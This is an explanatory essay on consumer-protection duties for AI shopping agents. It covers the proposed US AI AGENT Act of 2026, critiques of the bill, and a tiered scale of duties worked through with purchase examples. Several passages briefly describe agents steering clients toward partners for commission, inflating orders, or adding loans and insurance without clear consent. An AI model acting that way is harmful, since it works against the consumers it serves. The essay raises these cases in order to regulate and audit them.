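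The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess whether the borrower can repay. US federal law requires a similar check for mortgages and credit cards but has no general equivalent for personal loans. Under these rules, the lender doesn't have to consider whether the client could borrow more cheaply elsewhere. A client who can afford a five-year, $15,000 loan at 14% passes, even if another lender would charge her 9%, saving her about $2,260.

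Mortgage brokers come closest to owing a best-interest duty. Before the 2007 mortgage crisis, they earned more by steering borrowers into loans with higher interest rates. Most must now put the borrower's interests above their own, according to Van Loo. But no general statute places that duty on a company whose AI agent buys a washing machine for a consumer.

### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would create such a duty for some agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the bill (S. 5051) on July 21 without co-sponsors. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

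The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the bill as requiring agents to act in users' best interests. The U.S. Senate discussion draft of June 29 doesn't use that phrase, but it prohibits an agent from benefiting itself to the client's detriment, causing her reasonably foreseeable harm, or departing from her directions or reasonable expectations. The agent must also act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract, terms of service or consent can waive these duties.

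The draft contains no suitability test, but its duty of care might lead to something similar. A prudent person buying a washing machine for someone else would ask about the width of the cupboard it has to fit in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would write the detailed rules and enforce them, could state explicitly that AI agents are expected to ask such questions.

Under the bill, a deployer would have to register with the FTC before its agent used a covered platform's interface. In return, the platform would have to let the agent act on the same terms as the client herself. The bill covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so it wouldn't apply to an agent's dealings with a small insurer.

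The agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the client on request. These records would help an auditor less than the seven-item record for investments, because the draft doesn't mention recording the options the agent rejected. The client could also have her records deleted, which would protect her privacy but could destroy evidence for a later complaint.

The FTC could recognise independent bodies to certify agents. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies, so anyone alleging a breach would need evidence to overcome it. Certifiers would not be allowed to get most of their revenue from a single deployer or platform, but a certifier could still get all of its revenue from 20 deployers, any of which might leave for a more lenient certifier. The value of the presumption therefore depends on the quality of the certification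 tests.

### Who pays for a mistake

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The firm gives the example of a client who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The client, hotel, platform and deployer could each argue that someone else should pay. The bill also leaves open when an agent's purchase legally binds the client.

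The June draft would set up a working group on agents' mistakes, but the group's task is to prevent harm to businesses and the government, with no mention of clients. The draft expressly attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the deployer, but it is less clear who is responsible for a single bad booking.

Existing law helps in some cases. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* points to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, adopted by most US states, which already recognises purchases by automated agents. If a client and a retailer agree on a spending limit and the retailer fails to apply it, the client may be able to reverse a purchase above that limit. The hotel guest set no limit, but her deployer could have asked for one before booking. A deployer should also refund any amount above a limit that its agent ignores.

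Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology is ready for the bill. She argues that developers can't yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted, and that an honest mistake about what a client wants may look the same as favouring a partner. She is right about a single purchase, but paired tests that vary only the commission can reveal favouritism across many purchases.

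Goodman also worries about the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. A registry that determines which agents can reach the largest platforms would give the FTC considerable power over the market, and that power would be open to political pressure.

### Van Loo's case for more help

Van Loo starts from the opposite concern, that consumers get too little help. He traces the problem to the 1930s, when Congress strengthened unions for workers and regulated stockbrokers for investors, but its consumer laws only policed sellers because hardly anyone then helped consumers buy. Shopping has since become far more complicated. In research he cites, people on Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, paid roughly 30% more for prescriptions because they chose the wrong plan.

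Software could have prevented many such mistakes, but Van Loo argues that businesses have blocked it with lawsuits and technical barriers. AutoSlash rebooked rental cars when prices fell, until leading rental companies cut off its access. PriceZombie showed shoppers how Amazon's prices had changed over time. After Amazon withdrew its data feed, the start-up reportedly lost 90% of its revenue within days. More recently, Amazon has blocked ChatGPT's and Perplexity's shopping tools. No study has counted how many services failed this way, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

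He wants the law to give helpful agents access and then make sure they are loyal, with a fiduciary duty for some. The AI AGENT Act attempts both. His account also implies a risk that heavy duties could protect the incumbents he criticises. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year. A company with 100 million clients would pay two cents per client, while a start-up with 50,000 would pay $40. The June draft even counts a person who runs an agent for herself as a provider, so she would have to register too.

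Removing the duties altogether could also favour incumbents, because clients who can't tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one may choose a brand they already know. Clients often misjudge whom an agent represents. In an FTC survey from around 1980, 72% of home buyers believed that a broker working for the seller represented them. A clear ban on hidden conflicts would help an honest start-up convince clients that it is loyal, and would cost much less than a full suitability process for every purchase.

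### A scale of duties

A deployer could base the duty for each purchase on how much the client could lose, how easily she could undo the purchase, and how well she can judge the result. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly put finance and health care first in their case for a duty of loyalty.

| Level | When it applies | What the deployer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | She could lose up to $100, can undo the purchase and can judge the result | Follow her instructions, avoid hidden conflicts and record the purchase |
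| Middle | She could lose $100 to $2,000, or can't easily undo the purchase | Also ask for facts that could change the choice, compare total costs and confirm before committing |
| Full | She could lose more than $2,000 or come to serious harm, or can't judge the result until it is too late | Also keep a client profile, check the purchase against it, record the strongest alternative and refuse to propose a bad match |

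If a purchase meets the conditions for two levels, the stricter level applies. The dollar limits are only examples, and $100 matters much more to some clients than to others. A deployer can't adjust the limits to a client's income without asking about it, which would defeat the purpose of a light duty. The deployer could instead start everyone at the same limits and let each client choose lower ones.

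The scale has to be based on the possible loss because the price can understate it. A life insurance policy might cost only $15 a month, or $180 a year, but if the agent enters a wrong answer about the client's health, the insurer may refuse to pay her family $250,000. The policy therefore belongs at the full level.

Deployers could also try to stay at the basic level by splitting purchases, so the software should add up related orders and count a subscription at its yearly cost. It should also check for credit offers at checkout. If the agent accepts an offer to pay for a $900 washing machine in instalments, it has taken out a loan as well as bought the machine, so the loan needs its own check.

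#### A $30 household order

The client asks for detergent and paper towels. If the agent picks the wrong brand, the client will notice when the order arrives and can return it, so the basic duty is enough. The agent shouldn't ask about her income or her plans. Allergies are an exception because a refund can't undo a reaction, so the agent should ask about them once and remember the answer.

A small order can become expensive when it is repeated. Owens and Law (2026) report in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its AI assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. People who buy more may simply be more likely to use Sparky. But if an agent raised a weekly $30 order by 35%, the client would spend an extra $546 a year. The agent should therefore buy only what she asked for and show her a running total.

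#### A $1,200 flight

A client booking a flight can judge the price and departure time, but she may not notice a baggage fee or a strict cancellation rule until she has paid, so the middle duty applies. Owens and Law would require the agent to find the cheapest flight that fits her criteria, whatever commission another airline pays.

Her criteria may leave out something important. Suppose the $1,200 ticket is non-refundable, while a $1,320 ticket on the same flight is fully refundable. If p is the chance that she cancels, the refundable ticket costs less on average when

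1,320 × (1 − p) < 1,200, or p > 9%

An agent booking a flight for a traveller needs to ask how likely her plans are to change, but not why she is travelling or how much she has saved. Before it pays, it should show her the dates, airports, total price and cancellation terms. If she has already picked the exact flight and fare, the agent only has to book it correctly.

#### A $15,000 loan

An agent handling a loan needs to meet the full duty, because a mistake can cost the client thousands of dollars and the client may not discover it for months. Suppose a lender offers a loan at 9% over either five or seven years.

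| Term | Monthly payment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | $311 | $3,680 |
| Seven years | $241 | $5,270 |

If she asks for "the lowest payment", the seven-year loan meets her request but costs about $1,590 more in interest than the five-year loan. The agent should show her the monthly payments and the interest costs and ask which matter more to her. If she has only $250 a month left after essential spending, she cannot afford the five-year loan, and the seven-year loan would leave her $9 a month for unexpected expenses. The agent should then ask whether a smaller repair would do, and it should not propose the full loan unless her circumstances change.

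### Questions, "best" and paternalism

The scale reduces the number of questions, but they are still a nuisance. A client who places 100 small orders a year, with three questions per order, would face 300 questions and would probably stop reading them. An agent should ask only when a plausible answer would change what it buys, and it can reuse earlier answers. However, Goodman cites a warning from the scholars Bartholomew and Becher that an agent trained on past purchases could keep a client's tastes from changing. The agent should therefore let old preferences expire and sometimes show her something unfamiliar.

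People also disagree about what makes a product "best". One client wants the cheapest washing machine, another the quietest, and a third the easiest to repair. For ordinary shopping, a deployer can leave this choice to the client. The agent can ask the client what matters and then avoid options that are plainly worse, such as the same machine at a higher price. An auditor can check both steps without deciding which machine the client should have wanted.

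The paternalism objection is strongest for purchases that affect only the client's comfort. If she wants a $1,200 flight for a weekend away, the agent should check whether the flight fits her plans, but it should let her judge what the trip is worth and not tell her to save the money. A loan is different because the payments last for years and may fall on her family as well. Even if the agent refuses to propose a loan, she should still be able to apply for it herself.

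### Where the basic duty is enough

A duty only to follow instructions and avoid hidden conflicts of interest is enough when the client has named the product or the criteria, can tell whether she got what she asked for, and can easily return it. Most groceries, household goods and replacements for things she already owns meet these conditions. The duty would also be enough for the washing machine if she chose the model and measured the cupboard herself, but if she asks the agent to choose the machine, it has to ask her for the cupboard's width.

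The basic duty isn't enough when the agent chooses an insurance or credit product, however small the payment. A client can understand the price of a policy but not what it excludes, and an agent can follow the instruction "find me $400 today" by arranging a loan the client can't repay. An auditor should check the purchases a deployer has labelled "basic" for insurance policies, instalment plans and automatic renewals, because an agent can add any of them to an ordinary order with one click.
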